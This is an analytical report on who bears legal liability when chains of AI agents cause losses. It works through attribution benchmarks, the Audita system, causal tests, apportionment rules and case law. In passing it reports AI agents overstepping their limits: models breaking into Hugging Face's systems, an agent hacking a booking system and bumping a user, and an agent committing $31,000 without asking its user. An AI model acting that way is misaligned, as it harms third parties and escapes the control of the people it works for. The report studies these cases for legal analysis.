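The impressive result in the last row comes from an easier test, Who&When Pro. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the test's builders took successful runs, inserted an error into each, and kept only the runs that then failed. This gave them 12,326 failures in which they know where the error is. When the model that gave Deng and colleagues their best results simply reads the whole log, it finds the right step 69.7% of the time on Who&When Pro, compared with 17.9% on Who&When.

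Deng and colleagues' method picks the wrong step in almost half of cases, so it is not good enough to decide a lawsuit. It can still save an investigator time, because it gets within three steps of the error 72% of the time on Who&When.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that even a good reader cannot tell from a transcript what caused a failure and what merely happened before it. They want investigators to restore the agent to an earlier state, change only the suspected cause and let it run again.

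A system restored from a saved state may not run as it did originally. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test system whose tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each one. When tools failed 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 restored states ran differently from the original, and at a 20% failure rate, 20 did. Yet five copies restored from the same state always agreed with each other, so an investigator who compared only the copies would have thought the method worked. The saved states had left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers, and restoring that as well fixed every case. The test did not involve a language model, which would add randomness of its own.

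These benchmarks also treat each failure as having a single culprit. In the version of the supplier's case where all three agents made a mistake, only the credit-data firm would be at fault under the benchmark's rule, because its agent's mistake came first. That rule is sensible for someone fixing software, but it doesn't justify excusing the other two firms from responsibility.

### How Audita shares out responsibility

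Audita, the system of signed and sealed messages that Du and Chen propose, can hold several parties responsible at once. After someone declares an outcome harmful, it works in four steps:

1. It collects the verified messages that led to the outcome.
2. It discards messages whose effects never reached the outcome, such as an order that a machine never carried out.
3. It calculates how far the outcome depended on each remaining message, and reruns the system without that message to check. It also considers messages that somebody should have sent but didn't.
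4. It checks whether each party broke a duty that was on record beforehand. A party is culpable only if it broke a duty and also contributed to the outcome.

Du and Chen tested Audita on agents solving school maths problems. A planner passed each problem to three solvers, an aggregator combined their answers and a verifier checked the result. Each method's score is the distance between the responsibility it assigned and the correct responsibility, so lower is better. Audita scored 0.159, and a language model that named one culprit scored 0.589. In at least 95% of the failures, a solver had made a mistake and the aggregator had failed in its duty to catch it, so naming one culprit almost always left out another.

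In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita blamed no one, but the language models always blamed someone, even though their instructions allowed them to answer "NONE".

The comparison favours Audita, because Du and Chen define correct responsibility with the same theory that Audita uses to calculate it. They have not tested Audita on agents in commercial use. It also loses its advantage when nobody can rerun the agents. On the Who&When logs, a reduced version found the right agent 40.8% of the time and the right step 32.1% of the time, about as often as an ordinary language model.

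The verdicts also depend heavily on the duties the parties have registered. When Du and Chen changed only those duties, the finding on culpability changed in about 70% of cases. The three companies in the supplier's case would therefore need to agree on duties before anything went wrong, such as a duty for the sourcing firm's agent to pass on every warning it receives.

### Four tests of who caused the loss

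Audita's third step relies on a measure of how much an outcome depended on each party. Lawyers, computer scientists and economists have proposed several such measures, which can give different results even in a simple case.

Imagine a different arrangement in which the three agents each rate the supplier independently, and the retailer drops it if at least two ratings are negative. Four tests could decide who caused the loss:

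- **But-for:** Would the retailer have kept the supplier if this agent's rating had been positive?
- **NESS:** Was this agent's rating a necessary element of a sufficient set? In other words, is there a group of ratings that was enough to drop the supplier, but would not have been enough without this one? The legal scholar Richard Wright set out this test in 1985.
- **Degree of responsibility:** How many other ratings would have to change before the outcome depended on this agent's? If the smallest such number is *k*, the degree is 1/(*k* + 1). Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed this measure in 2004.
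- **Shapley value:** If the negative ratings arrived one at a time in random order, how likely is it that this agent's rating would be the one that tips the decision? The idea comes from game theory.

| Test | Two negative ratings: result for each of the two agents | Three negative ratings: result for each of the three agents |
|---|---|---|
| But-for | A cause | Not a cause |
| NESS | A cause | A cause |
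| Degree of responsibility | 1/(0 + 1) = 1 | 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/3 |

With two negative ratings, the tests give the same answer about who caused the loss. Changing either rating would have saved the supplier, and the agent that gave a positive rating bears no responsibility under any test.

With three negative ratings, no agent passes the but-for test. If any one agent had given a positive rating, the other two would still have been enough to drop the supplier, so each firm can say that its agent made no difference. The NESS test still counts each rating as a cause because each is a necessary part of a pair that is sufficient to drop the supplier. For the degree of responsibility, one other rating has to change before the outcome depends on a given agent, so *k* is 1. Each agent's Shapley value is 1/3 because the second rating to arrive always decides the outcome,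 and each agent comes second in two of the six possible orders.

Only the Shapley values can divide the money directly, because they add up to 1. Each responsible firm would pay $150,000 in the first case and $100,000 in the second. The degrees of responsibility add up to 2 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, and Du and Chen warn that they are not shares.

The Shapley value does not account for how careful anyone was, so a firm whose agent checked the court records pays as much as one whose agent guessed. The result can also depend on whether the court counts agents or owners. Suppose all three ratings are negative and the sourcing firm runs two of the agents. If the court adds up the agents' values, the sourcing firm owes two-thirds, or $200,000. If the court treats each owner as one party, the sourcing firm owes all $300,000, because its two ratings are enough to decide the outcome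 and the other firm's single rating never changes the decision.

A court would more likely use a causal test to decide which firms belong in the case, then set their shares by how careless each one was.

### When one of the firms cannot pay

Suppose a court puts 50% of the fault on the retailer, 30% on the sourcing firm and 20% on the credit-data firm. Their shares of the $300,000 are $150,000, $90,000 and $60,000. But the sourcing firm is insolvent and can't pay any of its share.

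Under several liability, each firm owes only its own share, so the supplier collects $210,000 and loses the other $90,000. Under joint and several liability, the supplier can collect the whole $300,000 from either solvent firm. The firm that pays can then ask the others for their shares, but it will get nothing from the insolvent sourcing firm. Legal systems differ on whether the paying firm must bear that $90,000 alone or can share it with the other solvent firm.

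| Rule | Retailer ends up paying | Credit-data firm ends up paying | Supplier's remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $150,000 | $60,000 | $90,000 |
| Joint and several; supplier collects from the retailer, which bears the shortfall | $240,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several; supplier collects from the credit-data firm, which bears the shortfall | $150,000 | $150,000 | $0 |
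| Joint and several; the solvent firms share the shortfall in the ratio 50 to 20 | $214,286 | $85,714 | $0 |

Joint and several liability also lets the supplier collect its money first and leave the firms, which have the records, to argue over who owes what. The obvious objection is that a firm with a fifth of the fault can pay half the loss, as in the third row. Some places compromise. Texas, for example, generally applies joint and several liability only to defendants that are more than 50% responsible. The retailer is exactly 50% responsible, so the supplier would still lose $90,000 under that rule.

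Joint and several liability seems fairer to the supplier, which had no say in which companies the retailer's agent consulted. The retailer chose the sourcing firm and could have checked its finances or required it to carry insurance. This reasoning applies less well to the credit-data firm, which may not have known the retailer was involved.

The supplier still has to prove that each firm it sues contributed to the loss, which is one reason Srinivasan wants a record of every handoff. Srinivasan also wants legislators to say how to divide liability when agents from different companies combine without a person choosing the combination. The options are joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault, or a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. In the supplier's case, that would be the developer of the buying agent, who could try to rebut the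 presumption.

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a different rule, the "Downstream Principle", which makes an agent responsible for the information it accepts because it is free to reject it. The retailer's agent acted on the bad report, so most of the responsibility would fall on the retailer as its owner. This gives the supplier an obvious company to sue, but it leaves the credit-data firm with little reason to check its data. The rule is also hard to reconcile with the SCHUFA ruling, in which the court focused on the upstream agency that produced the score. Burgess does allow negligence to shift responsibility, so a careless credit-data firm might still bear some of it.

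### Can the shares always add up to 100%?

All of these rules assume that a court can find somebody to bear every part of the loss. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that for some systems this is impossible. They set four requirements, or axioms, for a fair division of responsibility:

- **Attributability:** Only those who helped cause the outcome bear responsibility for it.
- **Foreseeability bound:** Nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
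- **Non-vacuity:** At least one party bears more than a trivial share.
- **Completeness:** The shares add up to 100%.

Their theorem applies to feedback loops that contain both people and AI agents. In one example, a diagnostic agent informs a treatment agent, a doctor reviews the recommendation, and her updates go back to the diagnostic agent.

They give each AI agent a "compound autonomy" score by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other how independent its beliefs are of hers. If *n* is the number of people and agents in the smallest such loop, and Λ is the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in a loop of this kind, the proof goes as follows:

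1. Nobody in the loop can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, because nobody can fully predict what the AI agents will do.
2. By the foreseeability bound, nobody's share can be larger than 1 − Λ.
3. Nobody outside the loop caused this outcome, so all the shares together come to at most *n*(1 − Λ).
4. Completeness requires a total of 1. This is impossible if *n*(1 − Λ) is less than 1, which is the same as Λ > 1 − 1/*n*.

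Tibebu and Shemtaga call the threshold, 1 − 1/*n*, the "Accountability Horizon". For the doctor and her two agents, it is about 0.67. If Λ were 0.7, each of the three could bear at most 30% of the responsibility, and 10% would belong to nobody. Better audits would help only if they also made the agents less autonomous. The proof does not use non-vacuity.

The theorem does not cover the supplier's case, because no person took part in that chain. The same goes for two pricing programs that react only to each other. So the theorem leaves out the most fully automated systems, where a responsible person is hardest to find. It would apply if a buyer at the retailer kept correcting the agent and the agent adapted to her corrections, but only if the agent was autonomous enough.

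Nobody knows how many real systems cross the threshold. Tibebu and Shemtaga's worked examples use invented numbers, which give a Λ of only 0.175 for the doctor's agents. They also tested the formulas on 3,000 randomly generated systems. The formulas behaved as expected, but the test doesn't show that real agents are this autonomous.

The foreseeability bound is the most doubtful assumption. If a builder throws bricks off a roof without looking, with a 10% chance of hitting someone, and hits a passer-by, the bound lets him bear at most 10% of the responsibility, and no one else is there to bear the rest. The axioms therefore conflict even when one person acts alone and no AI is involved. Courts avoid this problem by asking whether a careful person would have taken the risk, and they don't reduce the builder's share just because the accident was unlikely.

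The first step of the proof is also doubtful when an outcome is common. If a loop drops 95% of the suppliers it reviews, anyone can predict with 95% confidence that it will drop the next one, however unpredictable its agents are.

One reply to the theorem is that the law already has rules that do not depend on foresight. Strict liability makes a firm pay for harm it caused even if it took every precaution. Without the foreseeability bound, no one's share is capped, so the shares can add up to 100% again. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that dropping the requirements on causation and foresight is one way to avoid the theorem's result, so the reply succeeds for strict liability.

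Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong, as an employer does for an employee. Under the theorem, AI agents can themselves hold shares of responsibility, so this rule could pass an agent's 30% on to its owner. But if the bound still limits the agent's share, the missing 10% remains unassigned. Vicarious liability solves the problem only if the law also stops basing that share on what the agent could foresee.

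Both rules determine who pays, which is what the supplier cares about most. They don't determine whether anyone deserves punishment, for which foresight matters much more, or how three liable owners should divide the payment.

### When many agents contribute a little

Dividing a loss also becomes less practical as the number of contributors grows. Suppose 101 firms' agents all rate the supplier negatively, and 51 negative ratings are enough for it to be dropped. No agent is a but-for cause. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/51 and a Shapley value of 1/101, or about $2,970 of the loss. Suing 101 firms for $2,970 each would cost far more than the supplier could win.

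Courts have faced a similar problem with medicines. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women blamed their illnesses on DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, but could not tell which of many manufacturers had made the pills. California's Supreme Court allowed market-share liability, under which each manufacturer before the court would pay in proportion to its share of the market unless it could prove that it had not made those pills.

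Dividing the loss by market share could help a supplier that knows one of two data firms falsely reported it as bankrupt but cannot find out which. If firm A sells 60% of such reports and firm B sells 40%, A would pay $180,000 of a $300,000 loss and B would pay $120,000. But agents can differ in accuracy, unlike the DES pills, which were all much the same. If tests show that A's agent is wrong 1% of the time and B's 4%, then of every 1,000 reports, A produces 6 false ones and B produces 16. It would be fairer for B to pay 16/22 of the loss, or about $218,000, which would also reward A for building a better agent.

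Market-share liability is less suitable when everyone involved caused the harm together. In the DES cases, each victim had a culprit but could not identify it. A supplier harmed by 101 negative ratings may know exactly who took part and still have no single culprit.

Another option is to make the group liable as a whole. Tibebu and Shemtaga note that their impossibility result no longer holds if it is enough that the group caused the outcome. Tomašev and colleagues point to company law, under which a firm can be liable as a single legal entity without its employees being liable. They suggest creating something similar for groups of agents.

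Unlike a company, though, a collection of agents from different companies has no bank account. A marketplace could solve this by making firms pay into a common fund before their agents can trade. If 60 firms each paid $5,000, the fund could cover the supplier's whole loss, and the members could then argue about who should refill it. Careful firms would pay for careless ones unless the fund charged more to members with bad records. The fund also requires someone to control who can join, so it would not work where agents meet on the open internet.

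It may also be right that nobody pays, as in the case of the three cautious agents whose safety margins together pushed a supplier over the retailer's risk limit. If every firm acted reasonably, the supplier's loss looks much like the ordinary loss of a customer who misjudged it. A regulator could still require agents to state whether an estimate already includes a safety margin. This rule would not repay the $300,000, but it could prevent a repeat. If only one agent had added a margin, the estimate would have been 3%, below the 4% limit, and the supplier would have kept its account.

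Regulators can also use evidence that is too weak for a lawsuit. Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their methods correctly identified which agent in the hand-built system made decisive errors most often, even though the methods often failed on individual logs. That could help a regulator decide whose agents to inspect first, but it would not prove which agent harmed this supplier.

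## Choosing whom to hold liable: deployer, developer or user

To recover a share of the $300,000 from the retailer or anyone else, the supplier needs a legal claim against that party. The possible defendants are the agents' deployers (the retailer, the sourcing firm and the credit-data firm), their developers (those firms' software vendors) and the user (whichever employee set the agents to work by asking for the supplier reviews).

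The supplier starts at a disadvantage because the agents cost it money but caused no injury or property damage. Courts in the United States and England usually reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses, partly because one mistake can cost many people money. Much of the supplier's case depends on fitting one of the exceptions to this rule.

### Suing the deployer

In a negligence claim, the supplier must show that the deployer owed it a duty of care, that the deployer was careless, that the carelessness caused the loss, and that the law compensates this kind of loss. Carelessness looks easy to prove against the retailer, which let a program end a $300,000 contract without anyone checking. A duty of care and a loss the law compensates are harder to prove because of the rule on financial losses.

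Vicarious liability makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit on the job. If it also covered agents, the supplier would not have to prove that the retailer's managers were careless. The usual justification for the rule is that the employer profits from the work, controls it and can insure against mistakes. The same is true of a company that runs an agent, and it would be odd if the retailer could escape liability by replacing a careless buyer with a program that makes the same mistakes.

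But vicarious liability requires the employee to have done something wrong, and an AI agent owes nobody a duty. The law firm Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* asks whether AI agents are "agents" in the legal sense, since they have no legal personality. A court could get around the lack of a duty by asking whether a person who did the same thing would have been careless. Chains of agents add another difficulty, because employers do not usually answer for independent contractors, and the sourcing firm's agent is much more like the retailer's contractor than its employee. The analogy would therefore make each company answer for its own agent, but not for the next company's.

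The best-known case about a deployer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline refused to refund the difference because its actual policy did not allow claims after travel.

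Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument. It found that the airline owed the customer a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and had misled him. He received about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

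The ruling does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is sound. Still, it helps the supplier less than it seems to, because Moffatt was a customer who read the false statement and relied on it, whereas the supplier never saw the credit report and only the retailer's agent relied on it.

UK regulators have taken a similar position. In October, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) set out how existing law applies to personal AI agents. The DRCF's four members are the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commission (ICO) and Ofcom, the communications regulator.

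The most specific rule is in the CMA's guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). A business is responsible for what its agent does, just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. It can use a contract to pass the cost on to its vendor, but it remains liable to the regulator, as SCL's *When AI Acts* notes.

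On 16 November the four regulators wrote to ministers, giving an update on their work and stating what they expect from firms that bring personal agents to market (DRCF, 2026). Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the regulators' complaint that engagement by firms "has not been consistently early or open". He welcomes the letter but criticises the government for not saying how agents may use public services on people's behalf. A week later the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) extended this work to finance, setting expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

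The ICO has also made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about recent tests of agents. In *AI agents*, Neely (2026) quotes an ICO director as saying that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". Neely rightly adds that these are enquiries, not penalties, and that the ICO acknowledges that current methods of training models are hard to reconcile with data protection law.

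In the United States, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, took a similar position on 25 September. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson wanted to enforce existing law before writing new law, and accused companies of using human-sounding language about agents to avoid liability. Ferguson said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does so, nobody asks what to do about the tool.

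This was a change of emphasis for Ferguson, who had dissented two years earlier when the FTC penalised Rytr over an AI writing tool that could produce fake reviews. The agency later cancelled that order under his leadership. His two positions are compatible if the cases differ in whether anyone has shown actual harm. But his tool analogy is less helpful when an agent does something nobody asked for than when it does what someone told it to do.

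The FTC is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, a spokesperson confirmed on 30 September (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). The investigation began earlier in the year, and the agency expected to demand information from the companies within weeks, according to Capelouto and Gold's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (2026). METR evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, so the inquiry covers a tester as well as developers. An investigation could eventually lead to orders that change how companies deploy agents, but it would not normally repay a supplier.

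California now applies the principle in lawsuits. Since 1 January 2026, a law known as AB 316 has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the supplier sued in California, the retailer could not defend itself by saying that the agent made the decision. It could still argue that it could not have foreseen the loss, that something else caused the loss, or that the other companies share the fault.

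Srinivasan objects that when three companies' systems interact, AB 316 does not specify which company loses the defence. The wording seems to take it away from all three, since each used an AI system. The more serious gap is that the law does not say how to allocate responsibility, as *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) points out. The law also does not create a duty where none existed, so if the supplier has no claim for a purely financial loss, removing one of the retailer's defences does not give the supplier one.

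### Suing the developer

Product liability lets an injured person claim from a manufacturer, in principle without proving carelessness. She has to show that the product was defective, that she suffered a kind of harm the law covers, and that the defect caused it. The best argument for applying this to agents is that a developer can fix a fault once for every customer. Suppose a developer's agents tend to leave out warnings such as "match 62% certain" when they summarise a report. The developer could correct this in one update, whereas thousands of deployers would each have to discover it and work around it.

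Chains of agents make it harder to say what counts as a defect. An agent that accurately passes on a false report has worked as intended. Two agents that are each safe alone may also cause harm when they interact, as when pricing programs raised the price of a book about flies to $23.7 million.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive partly deals with this. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to Bird & Bird's *Law Commission announces review of the UK's product liability regime*. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale and the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to connect to it. An assistant that obeys any instruction from a shop's agent could therefore be defective even if it works well alone.

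The directive can also make companies other than the original developer liable. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control takes on the manufacturer's liability. Free open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for that product. The supplier cannot use any of these rules, because the directive does not cover its lost contract.

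The AI Liability Directive would have been more relevant. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Both companies and individuals could have used it. If a claimant had shown that a defendant was careless but could not reasonably prove that this affected what the AI system did, a court could have presumed that it had. The supplier might then have had to prove only that the retailer skipped a check it had a duty to make. But national law would still have determined which losses deserve compensation, so the supplier's claim could have failed on that point.

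The UK may follow the EU on product liability. The Law Commission's *Product liability*, a consultation that runs until 14 January 2027, proposes to treat software and AI systems as products, however suppliers deliver them. Claimants who find it exceptionally difficult to prove a defect could rely on a presumption instead. The proposals would add compensation for psychiatric harm and lost data, but not for a business's lost profits. The commission expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027, and any new law would come later.

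The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI developers if they consider AI socially useful (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*). Without strict liability, claimants would have to prove that a developer was negligent in testing, releasing or monitoring its system, and there are few settled standards for any of these.

Maarten Herbosch, a legal scholar, thinks existing law needs only limited changes. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, he would treat substandard training data as a manufacturing defect, the category in which product liability is strictest. This would help if a vendor had trained an agent on mislabelled bankruptcy records, but not if the data were fine and the agent still made a mistake.

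A developer can also be liable for doing a task that its customer delegated to it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleged that employers using Workday's software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. Workday argued that the employers made the decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it the traditional task of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. The judge distinguished Workday's software, as alleged, from software that mechanically applies an employer's criteria.

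In that ruling, the judge assumed that Mobley's allegations were true and did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. In May 2025 the judge let him seek out other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim. The case matters for AI agents because the more of a decision a vendor's system makes, the harder it is for the vendor to claim that it only supplies a tool. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor whose agent decides which suppliers a retailer keeps.

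This reasoning has limits. Workday dealt directly with the employers, while the credit-data firm may not have known that the retailer existed. *Mobley* also depends on laws against discrimination, which do not forbid a retailer from dropping a company because it wrongly thinks the company is bankrupt.

### Suing the user

Users are liable for what they ask an agent to do. If a buyer tells an agent to break into a rival's computer and it does, it is easy to hold her liable. She may also be liable for misuse, for example if she switches off a safeguard or ignores a clear warning. The best argument for user liability is that the user chooses the goal, benefits from the result, and is the only one who knows what she wants.

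It is harder to decide whether a user is liable when the instruction was ordinary. Axios describes an Australian user who asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another person from the class. Asking for a place does not mean he wanted the agent to take someone else's. He would be more clearly at fault if he had seen the agent propose the hack and approved it, or if the agent had done the same thing the week before.

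What the seller told him also matters. When Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK on 24 November, the CMA (2026) said sellers of such agents must explain the risks to consumers and make it easy to control what the agent can access and how much it can do alone. The terms must not contain surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong, and Meta changed its terms after talking to the CMA. A clause that makes the user responsible for everything could therefore be unfair. It also could not bind the person who lost her place in the class, since she never agreed to it.

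The user may not be the only one giving an agent instructions. A developer can set up a shopping agent to favour shops that share revenue with the developer, as The Regulatory Review notes, and the user never sees that instruction. The legal scholar Christina Lee calls such developers "shadow principals" and would adapt the duty of loyalty that agents owe their principals to cover them. If a hidden preference causes a bad purchase, it makes little sense to blame the user for choosing that agent.

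In the United States, the AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in 2026, would make it easier to establish what a user had asked for. It would require agents for consumers to keep records of their actions and to work under documented permission that is limited in scope and that the user can withdraw. It would also direct NIST to identify standards for how agents authenticate themselves to online platforms. The bill is not law, and it would not cover the retailer's buying agent because it deals with agents for consumers.

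A chain of agents weakens the case for holding the user liable because each handoff takes the work further from what the user asked for. The retailer's employee asked for supplier reviews, but she did not choose the credit-data firm or how its agent searched for bankruptcies. Suing her would also be pointless because she is unlikely to have $300,000, though her employer might.

### When nobody chose the combination

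Srinivasan sees a problem that remains whichever of the three the victim sues. A coordinating agent can select other companies' agents while it works, so that no person chose the combination that caused the harm. She argues that this strains three legal doctrines that courts might otherwise use:

- **Component parts:** The company that assembles a product normally answers for it, while the maker of a sound part usually does not. This assumes that somebody chose the parts in advance. A coordinating agent may assemble its "product" only when a task arrives, from agents its developer has never heard of.
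- **Employer liability:** An employer answers for work that it authorised someone to do. When agents pass a task from company to company, it becomes unclear who authorised the last one, and the first company may not know that the last one took part.
- **Joint wrongdoers:** The victim has to show that each company contributed to the harm, and few systems record enough about their handoffs to make this possible.

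One option she suggests is to presume that the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible. The victim would then know from the start whom to sue, and the developer would have to show that someone else should pay. The developer also built the part of the system that selects other agents, so it could make the agent refuse to work with those that keep no records.

Her argument only partly fits the supplier's case. People at the retailer hired the sourcing firm, and people at the sourcing firm hired the credit-data firm. Nobody reviewed the whole chain, but people could have discovered it without an agent. The argument is stronger when an agent finds its partners on an open market, although even then somebody decided to let it choose them.

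It can also be hard to say which agent was coordinating. The buying agent gave work to the sourcing firm's agent, which gave work to the credit-data firm's agent, so the first two each coordinated another agent's work. In other cases there is no coordinator, as when two pricing programs react to each other.

The presumption would probably work better against the retailer than against its vendor. The retailer decided to let its agent end contracts, and the vendor may have sold the same agent to a thousand companies that gave it no such power. If the software was faulty, the retailer could recover the money from the vendor. For a consumer's assistant, Srinivasan's version makes more sense, because a family cannot test an agent or negotiate with the company that built it.

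### When the law requires intent

In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was both developer and deployer, so there was no need to choose between the two. The legal dispute was about whether the hacking laws covered anything OpenAI had done.

The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies only if a person intentionally accesses a computer, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the intrusion. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that neither civil nor criminal hacking law is well suited to agents, although Ohm does not regard an agent's actions as independent of its creators. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents, according to Axios, so they may test other laws.

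*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post about the incident, proposes treating whatever an AI does as the act of the company that deployed it. If an offence requires intent, a court would ask whether the AI had it. One commenter replied that someone whose dog bites a stranger should pay for the stitches, but that it would be deranged to treat the owner as if he had bitten the stranger himself. This seems right, because compensation and punishment have different purposes, and a company can fairly be made to pay for an accident without being a criminal.

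Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, offer a more careful way to use an AI's behaviour as evidence. They do not want to give AI systems legal personality. A court would instead examine three features of a system and use each as a proxy for something the law normally looks for in a person:

| What the court examines | What it stands in for | What it might look for in the buying agent |
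|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Intent | Did the agent aim to cut the number of suppliers, or only to avoid risky ones? |
| Predictive processing | Foresight | Did it calculate what a false bankruptcy report would cost? |
| Safety architecture | Standard of care | Did anything make it check a report before ending a contract? |

The court would then place these findings in a graph of the people, companies and AI systems involved, to trace the behaviour back to human choices. In Mukherjee and Chang's example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The agents cannot be defendants, and the user can say that she only asked for a report. If the court looked at how the first agent instructed the others, it might find that the agent's developer had built no copyright check into it.

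The proposal is most convincing about safety architecture, because people design it and a court can compare it with what other companies do. Goal-directedness is a riskier proxy because an agent can pursue a goal that neither its developer nor its deployer wanted, and evidence of the agent's "intent" then shows little about what either of them intended. With three agents from three companies, the court would also have to decide whose choices shaped each goal.

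Yao focuses on the relationship between the person and the agent and suggests that courts use the interaction log to find where the agent departed from its assignment. The proposal matches different kinds of interaction to existing law:

| Interaction | Example | Closest existing law |
|---|---|---|
| The person controls each step | Text editing | Defective products and failure to warn |
| The person sets the goal and the agent chooses how to reach it | Arranging a speaking slot | The test of how far a client controls an independent contractor |
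| The agent advises and the person acts | A lawyer files a brief citing cases that ChatGPT invented | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation |
| The agent changes its own goals without checking with the person | A companion chatbot drifts into encouraging self-harm | An employee acting outside the job, and strict product liability |

The speaking slot comes from a real case, in which Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking opportunity, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay about $31,000 for a corporate sponsorship. For Yao, the crucial question is whether the sponsorship was part of a plan that Heyneman shared or a route the agent chose without presenting it to him. Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers, which would require agents to verify their limits, be open about uncertainty,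 check facts as they work and keep logs. Under that standard, the sourcing firm's agent should have reported the 62%.

This approach could give deployers a way to avoid liability, because an employer usually does not answer for an employee who abandons the job to do something of his own. Suppose the retailer told its agent only to recommend changes but gave it a login that could end contracts. If the agent ended one, the retailer could argue that the agent exceeded its assignment and that the developer should pay. A court ought to reject that argument, because the retailer was careless to give the agent that login.

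Yao's categories also describe one person and one agent. In the supplier's chain, a person gave the first agent its task, but the other two got theirs from other agents. A court would have to ask, for each company separately, what its people had authorised its agent to do for others.

### Fault or strict liability

A fault rule, which makes only careless companies pay, can lead companies to take the same precautions as they would under strict liability. But the choice of rule still affects who bears the remaining losses and how much companies use agents.

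Suppose the retailer's agents end 200 contracts a year, and four of those decisions are mistakes that each cost a sound supplier $300,000. Having an employee phone each supplier first would cost $50 a call, or $10,000 a year, and would prevent three of the four mistakes. The agents save the retailer $250,000 a year in wages.

A court would probably find it careless to skip a $10,000 precaution that prevents $900,000 in losses, so a fault rule would lead the retailer to make the calls. Strict liability would lead to the same decision, because the calls cost less than compensating for the losses they prevent. The two rules differ in who bears the loss from the one mistake that the calls don't prevent.

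| | Fault rule | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Wages saved | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Cost of phone calls | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |
| Compensation for the remaining mistake | $0 | −$300,000 |
| Retailer's yearly gain or loss | $240,000 | −$60,000 |

Under strict liability, the retailer would stop letting agents end contracts. That is a good result if the economy as a whole loses the $300,000, because the agents would cost more than they save. But a retailer that drops one supplier usually buys from another. If a rival supplier gains $200,000 from the lost orders, the overall loss is only $100,000, which is less than the agents save, so strict liability for the full $300,000 would end a useful practice.

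One reason to be cautious about strict liability for purely financial losses is that one party's loss can be another's gain. The argument for strict liability is stronger when agents cause injuries, because nobody gains what an injured person loses.

A commenter on the forum post about no-fault liability pointed out another advantage of strict liability. Under a fault rule, a company may avoid testing its agent because a record of known risks could later show that it was careless. If it has to pay anyway, it has more reason to look for problems. According to the same discussion, strict liability could also lead companies to put risky agents in separate firms with few assets. Victims would then be less likely to be paid unless those firms also had to carry insurance or post a deposit.

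The forum post argues that the party best able to prevent the harm should bear full responsibility, and that this party is whoever deploys the AI. Anat Lior, a law professor, told Axios that the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with a share for companies whose hosting or deployment choices contribute to harm. Both views can be right for different failures. An ordinary customer cannot stop an agent from hacking a booking system it was only supposed to use, but the agent's developer can train and test it not to. But the developer cannot know how much a particular retailer relies on a credit report before ending a contract.

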